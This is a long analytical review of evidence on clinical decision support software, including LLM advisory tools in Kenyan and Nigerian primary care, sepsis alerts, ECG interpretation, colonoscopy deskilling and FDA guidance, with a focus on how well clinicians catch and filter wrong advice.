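In a separate review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) looked for harm from the advice given by the earlier, button-operated version of the tool. For each of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, trained physicians compared the officer's first notes, the tool's response and the final record. The sample included only visits in which the officer had asked for the fullest form of advice, and these visits may have been harder than average.

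The physicians judged that 99% of responses followed local guidelines and found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4%. In one response, the model expanded "FGC", which the officer had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In 62% of visits, the advice led to no change in the record.

The physicians judged 115 responses (7.8%) to contain actively harmful recommendations, 37 of them a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. Harmful advice appeared in the final record in 67 of these visits, all of it in 25 and part of it in 42. The tool also helped reduce a risk in the officer's own first notes in 118 visits. The paper's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully mitigated, but its results section counts 67 as fully and 51 as partly mitigated.

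These figures suggest that officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only about 22% of the advice that could have made a risky plan safer. If so, their review was worse than no filter. Agweyu and colleagues also think officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice.

However, the records do not establish that the tool caused all 67. The study had no comparison group, and Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that an officer may have decided on a change before consulting the tool but not yet written it down. They later audited the responses classed as major concerns and found that many were matters of judgement. In most of the audited responses, the tool had failed to object to something, for instance by endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. One of the physicians accounted for ten of the 37 major concerns.

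This affects the comparison of 58% with 22%. If an officer leaves an existing mistake in the record, it counts as harmful advice adopted when the tool endorsed the mistake, and as good advice ignored when the tool pointed it out. An officer who never changed anything would therefore appear to prefer bad advice to good. We don't know how many of the 67 cases were existing mistakes that the tool endorsed, because the audit covered only the major concerns. Agweyu and colleagues do describe one case in which an officer followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic, so the tool did introduce some errors. The 67 is best read as an upper estimate of the number of these visits in which the tool caused the officer to adopt a harmful recommendation.

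Even on that reading, the tool reduced risk in more visits (118) than it may have increased it (at most 67). These counts do not account for how serious each risk was. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

The missed benefit was larger than either figure. In 362 visits, a quarter of the total, the officer kept to a potentially harmful plan even though the tool had given helpful guidance. The small share of advice that was poor may have contributed to this by leading officers to ignore the rest. Inappropriate advice often recommended a test or drug that the clinics did not have, and officers told interviewers that such responses made them lose confidence in the tool.

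### The trial that followed patients

Error ratings and notes are process measures because they describe what the clinician did or wrote, while outcome measures describe what happened to the patient. Hospitals usually care about process because they expect a better process to improve outcomes, but they have to test that expectation.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the automatic version of AI Consult in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, so all of an officer's patients were in the same group (a cluster-randomised trial). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and research assistants called the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed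 unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who did not know the patient's group decided which cases met this definition.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

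The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics do worse for other reasons, the raw percentages are misleading and the adjusted estimate is better. The adjusted estimate corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. But this is weak evidence of a benefit, because the direction of the result depends on the adjustment.

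The trial was too small to establish whether the tool reduces treatment failure. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect for a tool that officers can ignore. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients, by a standard calculation with the trial's own allowance for clustering. The control group may also have benefited from earlier use of the tool. Korom's rollout had ended in nearly all the same clinics four days before the trial began, so some of the control officers had probably used AI Consult for weeks. If they remembered what they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would be smaller.

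Rare harms are even harder to detect. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, to the tool. With no such harm among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,560. At 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 250 seriously harmed patients. The real number may well be zero, but the trial can't rule out 250, even if reviewers recognised every harm the tool caused. The paper's abstract calls the assistance safe, but its discussion warns against treating the lack of an observed difference as proof of equal safety.

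A 14-day follow-up also misses harms and benefits that take longer to appear. If an officer overlooks high blood pressure, the patient will probably feel no worse two weeks later but may have a stroke in ten years.

The tool did improve the records. Among 2,000 visits that physicians reviewed in detail, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. On this basis, the University of Birmingham headlined its announcement *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The headline is defensible as a statement about process, but the researchers had chosen treatment failure in advance as the main outcome.

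Better treatment plans might have made no difference to outcomes because most of these patients would have recovered anyway. About 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, and a better plan for a cold makes little difference after two weeks. Penda's standards were already fairly high, which left less to improve. Another possibility is that the records improved more than the care did. The software lets officers copy parts of the tool's suggestions into the record, so a good treatment plan may partly be text generated by the model.

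More specific measures of the process give some support to the last explanation. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever in the group with the tool and 79% in the other group. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults in the group with the tool and 5.5% in the other group. Neither comparison shows a clear difference, but both involve few cases, especially the one on antibiotics, so they do not rule out a modest improvement.

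The trial also shows how officers dealt with red alerts, the tool's serious warnings. Physicians reviewed 1,000 responses that came with these alerts, and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians considered the officer's choice justified in only 28% of visits. Since nearly all the advice was sound, officers must have been failing to follow good advice in most of the unjustified cases. Under-reliance seems to be the more common problem at Penda, as in the trial by Wu and colleagues, where physicians left good suggestions from the model out of their plans.

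The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. A model newer than GPT-4o might give better advice, though officers would still have to act on it.

### Three verdicts on the same care plans in Nigeria

If notes can improve more than care does, a study needs judges who know more about the patient than the notes contain. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) set up such a study in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, reported in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* In 660 visits, one of 21 community health workers examined the patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician at the clinic then saw the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so the model's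 advice never affected anyone's care.

This gave the researchers two plans for each patient, one from before the advice and one after. The physician who had treated the patient compared them without being told which was which. For 59 patients, academic physicians who had never met the patient judged the same two plans from the written notes. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

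After receiving the model's advice, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. They reported after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. The three sources of evidence disagreed on whether the model had improved care.

| Basis for the judgement | Rate before the advice | Change after the advice |
|---|---|---|
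| Academic physicians reading notes, 59 patients | 63% of plans had an error | 16 points lower |
| Physicians who treated the patients, the same 59 patients | 93% of plans had an error | 4 points lower, not significant |
| Physicians who treated the patients, 450 patients | 64% of plans had an error | 1 point lower, not significant |
| Laboratory tests for three conditions | 7.4% of treatment decisions did not fit the result | 0.4 points lower, not significant |

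The model prevented a quarter of the faulty plans according to the academic physicians' ratings, but the physicians who had treated the same patients saw little improvement. In the larger group, the treating physicians found slightly fewer plans with a missing drug or missing care instructions, by about two percentage points each, but more tests that were unlikely to be useful.

The laboratory results explain that last finding. The advice led workers to skip some malaria tests that would have been negative, which was useful because the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. It also led them to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, but only one of each was positive. Testing everyone with relevant symptoms found anaemia in 11% of adults, so the model was apparently no good at picking out the patients who had it. The advice did not significantly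 reduce missed cases of any of the three conditions.

The treating physicians are not necessarily right where they disagree with the academic ones. Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academic physicians, who had more training, rated this advice more highly. They may have understood the long-term risk better, or the treating physicians may have known that a particular patient had come in for something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The laboratory tests cannot show which explanation is right. The 59 patients were also unusual, chosen mainly because the treating physician had rated the first plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans.

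Judges can favour a plan for reasons other than its quality. A treating physician had just written a plan for the same patient, and may have preferred plans that resembled it. The judges also guessed correctly which plan was assisted somewhat more often than expected by chance, and tended to rate a plan more favourably when they believed it was assisted. Adjusting for their guesses hardly changed the results.

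The study also measured how well the workers filtered the advice. The researchers had told them that it could be wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with. Abaluck and colleagues used the treating physician's plan as the standard and had GPT-5 classify whether each recommendation would move the worker's plan closer to it or further away. The advising model made 3.8 recommendations per patient, and about half would have moved the worker's plan closer. Workers followed 37% of the recommendations that moved their plans closer to the physician's and 34% of those that moved them further away. Their rescue rate in the formula for assisted error was therefore barely higher than their mis-adoption rate, so their review added little safety.

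Workers were better at judging recommendations about drugs than about laboratory tests. For prescriptions, they followed 52% of the recommendations that brought the plans closer together and 35% of those that moved them further apart. For laboratory tests, the figures were 48% and 45%. A worker may know a drug well enough to see that it does not suit the patient, but may see an extra test as harmless.

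Some of the bad advice probably came from incomplete notes. The researchers reran the model with the treating physician's description of the symptoms instead of the worker's. Its recommendations on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the worker's plan away from the physician's. So better notes would help only a little, unless the physicians' descriptions were also incomplete.

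Two features of the study limit how well its results apply to ordinary care. The workers knew they were being observed and that their plans would not be used, so they had neither the responsibility nor the pressure of a real decision. They also said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, so many cases were beyond their usual work. A physician might filter the same advice better.

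## Alerts, image readers and skill loss in routine hospital care

Clinical officers in Nairobi mostly ignored AI Consult's red alerts until Penda began to promote the tool. Hospitals have used advisory software for far longer, and their clinicians have both ignored alerts and accepted wrong readings. A newer concern is that regular use of a tool erodes the skill clinicians need to check it. Most of this evidence comes from observational studies, in which researchers did not control who used the tool or how, so each result may have another explanation.

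### Sepsis alerts

Alert fatigue develops when clinicians receive many alerts that need no action and begin to ignore important ones too. It is partly a loss of attention and partly a sensible response to experience. A nurse who has checked 30 flagged patients without finding sepsis has good reason to spend less time on the next one.

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. A team led by Andrew Wong tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

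*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the model's area under the curve in that test was 0.63. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports values from 0.47 to 0.83 in tests at other hospitals.

The 2021 study measured the model's accuracy, not how clinicians responded, so it gives a reason to expect alert fatigue but no direct evidence of it. It also covered a single academic hospital, and a different way of identifying sepsis from the records would have changed both percentages.

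Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from each hospital's patients, whereas the first used the same fixed weights everywhere. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

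To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases there. The share of encounters flagged is calculated from their other figures.

| Health system | Encounters flagged | Flagged encounters with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | about 19% | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | about 15% | 26% | 15% |
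| Emory Healthcare | about 8% | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | about 5% | 20% | 20% |

At Michigan, the new version would flag about as many patients as the old one did in the 2021 study, but it would find 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%. The comparison is rough because the two studies identified sepsis differently. The 60% figure excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the model's scores unreliable at that point. If these patients count as missed, the new version found about 42% of Michigan's cases. Staff had probably already recognised many of these early cases, so the lack of a reliable score may have done little harm.

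The new model could still cause alert fatigue. It calculates a score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. If each check took three minutes, finding that patient would take one to two hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

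Live alerts can also distort a test of the model. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had signs of organ dysfunction and clinicians had taken cultures and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. If staff ignore a correct alert and never treat the patient for infection, the alert counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the hospitals switched models. The hospitals had also already used alerts from the first version, so the switch probably changed clinicians' behaviour less than a completely new system would have.

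### What happens when clinicians respond to an alert

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed another sepsis tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Adams, Henry and colleagues studied its use at five hospitals in 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before antibiotic treatment began (*Nature Medicine*, 2022). When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for symptoms and severity.

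Clinicians evaluated 89% of all TREWS alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated, according to a companion paper in the same journal. Staff therefore do not always stop evaluating alerts when they are frequent.

However, the lower death rate doesn't show that TREWS saved lives. TREWS flagged every patient in the comparison, and the groups were divided by how soon a clinician confirmed the alert. A doctor on a quiet ward can confirm an alert sooner and also has more time for the patient's other care. Doctors may confirm sepsis quickly when the symptoms are typical and more slowly when other illnesses obscure the diagnosis, and patients with those other illnesses may be more likely to die whatever the doctor does. Doctors may also leave an alert unanswered because a dying patient has chosen comfort care. Adjusting for severity can account only for differences that appear in the medical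 record.

Some of the bias could instead make a prompt response seem less beneficial than it is, because staff may respond fastest to the patients who look sickest.

Researchers can avoid the problem by randomly choosing which patients' alerts clinicians see. Tarabichi and colleagues did this in MetroHealth's emergency department with a sepsis alert that also went to pharmacists. Patients whose alerts were shown received antibiotics sooner. The trial is better evidence that an alert can change care, although the pharmacists may have contributed as much as the software.

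Wong and colleagues note that the new Epic model generally has a lower area under the curve than studies have reported for TREWS. Those figures come from different hospitals and patients, and Epic's results varied widely between hospitals, so the comparison can't show which system would do better on the same ward.

### Wrong readings of heart rhythm

An electrocardiogram usually comes with a computer's interpretation, which a doctor then accepts or corrects. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 electrocardiograms, from 1,085 patients, on which the computer had reported atrial fibrillation. The computer had been wrong for 382 of the patients.

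In the study mentioned earlier, doctors accepted about a quarter of the wrong readings, those of 92 patients. Ninety patients had unnecessary further tests, and 39 of the 92 (42%) received inappropriate treatment, including rhythm drugs and anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding. In 43 patients, the wrong reading led to a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation, which could influence their treatment for years.

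A newer study found that doctors in primary care corrected fewer errors. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019), Lindow, Kron and colleagues reviewed electrocardiograms from 988 patients at 31 Swedish health centres. The computer had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm, in 89 of them. In one case, movement of the patient's left leg had produced a pattern that the software labelled as flutter. The doctor's own interpretation was on record for 77 of the 89 patients, and in 36 of these (47%) the doctor had accepted the error.

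Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need. None had a major bleed, and five later received a correct diagnosis at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service. In nine cases the doctor had asked a cardiologist, who corrected the reading every time. Specialist knowledge probably helped, but a doctor who asks a cardiologist may already suspect a mistake. Lindow and colleagues suggest that specialists at the anticoagulation service reread the electrocardiogram of each patient referred for treatment, which is the point where a wrong reading becomes dangerous.

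| Study | Setting | Computer readings that were wrong | Wrong readings that the doctor did not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 19% | 24% |
| Hwan Bae and colleagues, cited by Lindow and colleagues | Hospital | 9% | 15% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 9% | 47% |

Doctors' experience with electrocardiograms is a more likely explanation for the difference between Bogun's hospital and the Swedish health centres than a tendency to check more accurate tools less carefully. In Hwan Bae's hospital study, the software was about as accurate as in Sweden, yet doctors corrected 85% of its errors. Smith, who writes a blog about electrocardiograms, quotes an intermediate result from a 2019 study he led, in which 38% of the conventional software's wrong readings were still wrong after a physician's review.

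These figures do not show how many mistakes the software caused, because the doctors might have misread the same electrocardiograms without it. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues that compared junior hospital doctors who saw the computer's interpretation with those who did not. Seeing a wrong interpretation lowered the share of electrocardiograms read correctly from 57% to 48%, but doctors who did not see it still misread 43% of them. When the computer was right, seeing its interpretation raised accuracy from 53% to 68%.

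Bogun's and Lindow's teams also could not count cases in which both the software and the doctor missed atrial fibrillation, because their hospital and primary care studies looked only at electrocardiograms on which the computer had reported an abnormal rhythm.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, for instance because a tool has taken over part of the task. It could affect colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the live image of the bowel. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

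*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. The researchers compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after it, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the change.

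| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when using AI.

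The centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, or the additional patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they searched less carefully. They also had no comparison centres without AI, where a similar fall would have suggested that the season or the suspension of screening was responsible.

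The detection rate with the AI on was 25.3%, lower than the rate before the AI arrived, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Either of two causes could explain a fall both with and without the AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have searched less carefully and the AI made up for only part of the loss. In a trial that compared only the two later groups, the AI would appear to raise detection by 2.9 points, even though both groups had lower rates than before its introduction.

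The short period also makes it unlikely that the doctors lost their skills to AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills would not change much in a few months, which is why they think other changes over time are unlikely to explain the result. A change of habit, such as waiting for the software to mark a growth, is more plausible and would probably be easier to reverse.

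Chance may also have exaggerated the fall, which was largest at the centres with the highest initial rates. Unusually high rates tend to come down by themselves. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), but these adenomas are too rare for this study to rule out a meaningful change.

In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues offer a different interpretation. They suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may put more effort into other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if institutions let the skills doctors need to work without AI disappear. They recommend that hospitals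 measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it off. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

A larger Norwegian study has since found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, the inexperienced doctors' final rate did not differ significantly from their initial rate, so they showed no loss of skill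 and no clear gain.

This is better evidence than the Polish study, because the researchers planned the three phases in advance and followed the same doctors for longer. But it can't exclude a smaller loss of skill, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The measure would also miss a decline that affected only the smallest growths. The AI made no significant difference to the experienced doctors' results while they used it, so they may never have depended on it. The study also lacked a comparison group that never used AI, and several inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the final phase.

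Other studies suggest that AI can help doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a "reassuring signal". On current evidence, deskilling in colonoscopy is possible but unproven.

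### How skill loss would weaken the review

If deskilling does occur, it would also affect patients whose doctors are using the AI. When the software misses an adenoma, the patient depends mainly on the doctor to notice it unaided. A doctor's detection rate without AI therefore roughly measures how well they can catch what the software misses. The measure is only approximate because the software and a less practised doctor may miss different adenomas.

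In the formula for assisted error, skill loss turns some tool-only errors into shared errors. In the earlier example, the tool alone was wrong in 60 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians adopted its answer in 40% of them. Suppose that clinicians could no longer get 12 of those 60 cases right by themselves. The number of errors reaching patients in those 12 cases would rise from about five to 12.

A hospital may not notice that its clinicians are losing skill. They will make new mistakes in cases that the tool gets right, but the tool will correct some of these, so overall results may still look good. The loss becomes obvious only when the tool is wrong or unavailable. A hospital that measures only how clinicians perform with the tool could therefore conclude that they are supervising it well when they can no longer do so.

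### What incident reports record

The Swedish researchers found 36 errors that clinicians had accepted by rereading the electrocardiograms themselves. Hospitals and regulators can't reread everything, so they rely partly on reports from people who notice that something has gone wrong.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects medical device reports in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause such harm if they recurred. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, while clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA cautions that reports may be incomplete or unverified and cannot be used to calculate how often a device causes harm. One reason is that the database does not record how many times people used the device safely.

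Patient-safety organisations collect confidential reports from hospitals and clinicians about many kinds of events, including near misses. US law protects much of this information from use in lawsuits, which encourages people to report their own mistakes but makes it hard for outsiders to count cases involving AI. ECRI, a non-profit that runs one of these organisations, publishes a yearly list of health technology hazards. It ranked AI-enabled health technology first for 2025 and the misuse of AI chatbots first for 2026. ECRI bases these rankings on expert judgement about what deserves attention, not on a count of injuries.

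Both kinds of report can easily miss an error that a clinician has adopted. Suppose software wrongly reports atrial fibrillation, the doctor agrees and prescribes an anticoagulant, and the patient has a serious bleed. The medical record shows a doctor's diagnosis and a standard drug with a known risk of bleeding, so the bleed looks like a complication of correct treatment unless somebody rereads the electrocardiogram.

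If somebody discovers the mistake, the hospital will probably record it as the doctor's misdiagnosis, because the doctor signed the interpretation. The manufacturer can say that its software only makes suggestions, which the doctor was supposed to check. The FDA's rules count user error as one way a device can contribute to an injury, so the case could still be reportable. But the hospital first has to realise that the software influenced the doctor, which may be impossible if the record contains only the final diagnosis. The 12 Swedish patients who received needless anticoagulants had no major bleeding, so there was no serious injury to prompt a report.

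Reports to the FDA fit this pattern. *More than algorithms* (2023), by Lyell and colleagues, analyses 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. About 93% described a problem with the device and 7% a problem with its use, but the use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm. Staff may rarely misuse these devices, or they may notice a faulty device more easily than their own misplaced trust in a working one. The higher rate of harm may also arise because people report mistakes in use mainly when a patient is hurt.

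An ignored alert is easier to trace than bad advice that staff followed, because the software usually records when the alert appeared. A hospital that learns only from incident reports may therefore see more cases of staff ignoring good advice than following bad advice, even if following bad advice is more common.

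## What laws and liability rules ask of advisory software

In December 2016, the US Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act. Developers can sell this software without FDA review, and the FDA's device rules don't require them to report harm. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians check its advice, so Congress wrote into the law a version of the assumption that a clinician's review makes the software safe.

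### The four criteria for non-device software

Software must meet all four of the criteria that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
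3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on those recommendations.

Under the first criterion, a tool that marks up head CT scans or interprets electrocardiograms is a device, even if a doctor makes every decision. A language model that reads only the written record can meet the criterion. But the type of data only roughly indicates the possible harm, since a wrong dose suggested from a typed note can injure a patient as badly as a wrong mark on a scan. The types of data can also be hard to separate. One blood glucose result counts as medical information and a continuous monitor's readings count as a pattern, but the FDA acknowledges a continuum between them.

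### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The FDA published the current guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version. It reissued the document on 29 January after deleting leftover references to time-critical decisions from two pages.

The main change is to the third criterion. In 2022, the FDA treated software that gave one specific answer, or a risk score for a specific disease, as a device. It still holds that a specific output or directive fails the criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules.

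Enforcement discretion is less secure for a developer than an exemption. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that single-recommendation software still fails the third criterion and that the FDA can withdraw its discretion. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, overstates the change by describing this software as potentially non-device CDS.

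There is a safety argument for the new policy. According to Covington, another law firm, the 2022 version seemed to require a list of options even when only one was appropriate. Adding inappropriate options gives a tired doctor more chances to choose badly. However, the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so the developer has to judge first which options qualify. If the developer is wrong, the clinician may see a single bad recommendation and no alternatives to compare it with.

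The FDA illustrates the policy's limits with pairs of nearly identical tools. One tool estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart, and the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for it. The FDA does intend to enforce them if the same tool predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The tools in other pairs differ in urgency or in the type of data they use.

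| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if the software... | It keeps the software under oversight if it... |
|---|---|
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
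| Drafts a report and suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image |

The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act urgently is unlikely to have time to review the basis for advice, and that automation bias increases when there is no time to consider other information. It therefore also treats software as a device if the software detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's record and alerts staff.

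Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA does not say how far in the future a predicted event must be for the software to escape oversight. The transplant example suggests that 90 days is far enough, but the status of predictions between one day and 90 days ahead is uncertain. The forecast period is also a poor measure of how much time a doctor has to check the prediction. A hospital doctor warned of a possible heart attack within 24 hours may have half an hour to check the warning, while a family doctor who sees a ten-year risk estimate during a short appointment may have one minute.

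In the 2022 version of its guidance, the FDA discussed automation bias under the third criterion. It now discusses it under the fourth, as a reason a clinician may be unable to review advice independently. The move makes little practical difference, since urgent tools were already devices and still are. But the fourth criterion is a more logical place for the discussion, because automation bias affects whether a review works.

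Cooley objects that physicians make time-sensitive decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one paper, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. That is weak support, but newer medical evidence shows that clinicians have followed wrong advice on mammograms, wound photographs and electrocardiograms. Most of those decisions were not especially urgent, which suggests that overseeing only the tools used for urgent decisions leaves much of the problem unaddressed.

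### Whether clinicians can review advice, and whether they do

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the tool's purpose and intended users, listing its inputs, and explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. These recommendations are not binding, and a developer can choose another approach that enables independent review.

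One of the FDA's examples shows how much disclosure the agency expects. A tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, and the users have enough time and training. The tool is still a device because its developer does not adequately disclose the tool's inputs, the make-up of the development and test data, or the main variables behind each recommendation.

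Disclosure makes a review possible, but the clinician still has to do it. A tool meets the criterion whether doctors open its supporting information in 60% of cases or in 2%. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to show whether their design meets the criterion, but it does not ask how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. Even clinicians who read an explanation may gain little from it, as in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues.

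A doctor who reviews the basis for a discharge recommendation won't learn from it that the patient has stairs at home if the record doesn't mention them. A warning about missing data would help only if the developer had made the patient's housing an expected input.

It is unclear how a language model could meet the criterion. The guidance mentions AI only as one of several possible methods, and Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how generative AI products, such as chatbots for clinicians, could qualify. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any recommendation, but the justification may not reflect how the model produced the recommendation. A doctor who checks the justification may therefore not be reviewing the real basis for the advice.

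The FDA's ability to solve this is limited, because Congress based the criterion on what the developer intends, and a regulator can check a product's label more easily than how much attention a doctor pays. The agency could still ask for evidence from users more often.

### The case for lighter rules

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the new guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the 2022 version departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Device review adds cost and delay, which burden small developers most and are hardest to justify for low-risk tools. Delay can also harm patients. If a tool would prevent ten serious errors a month and cause two, each month of delay means eight more serious errors.

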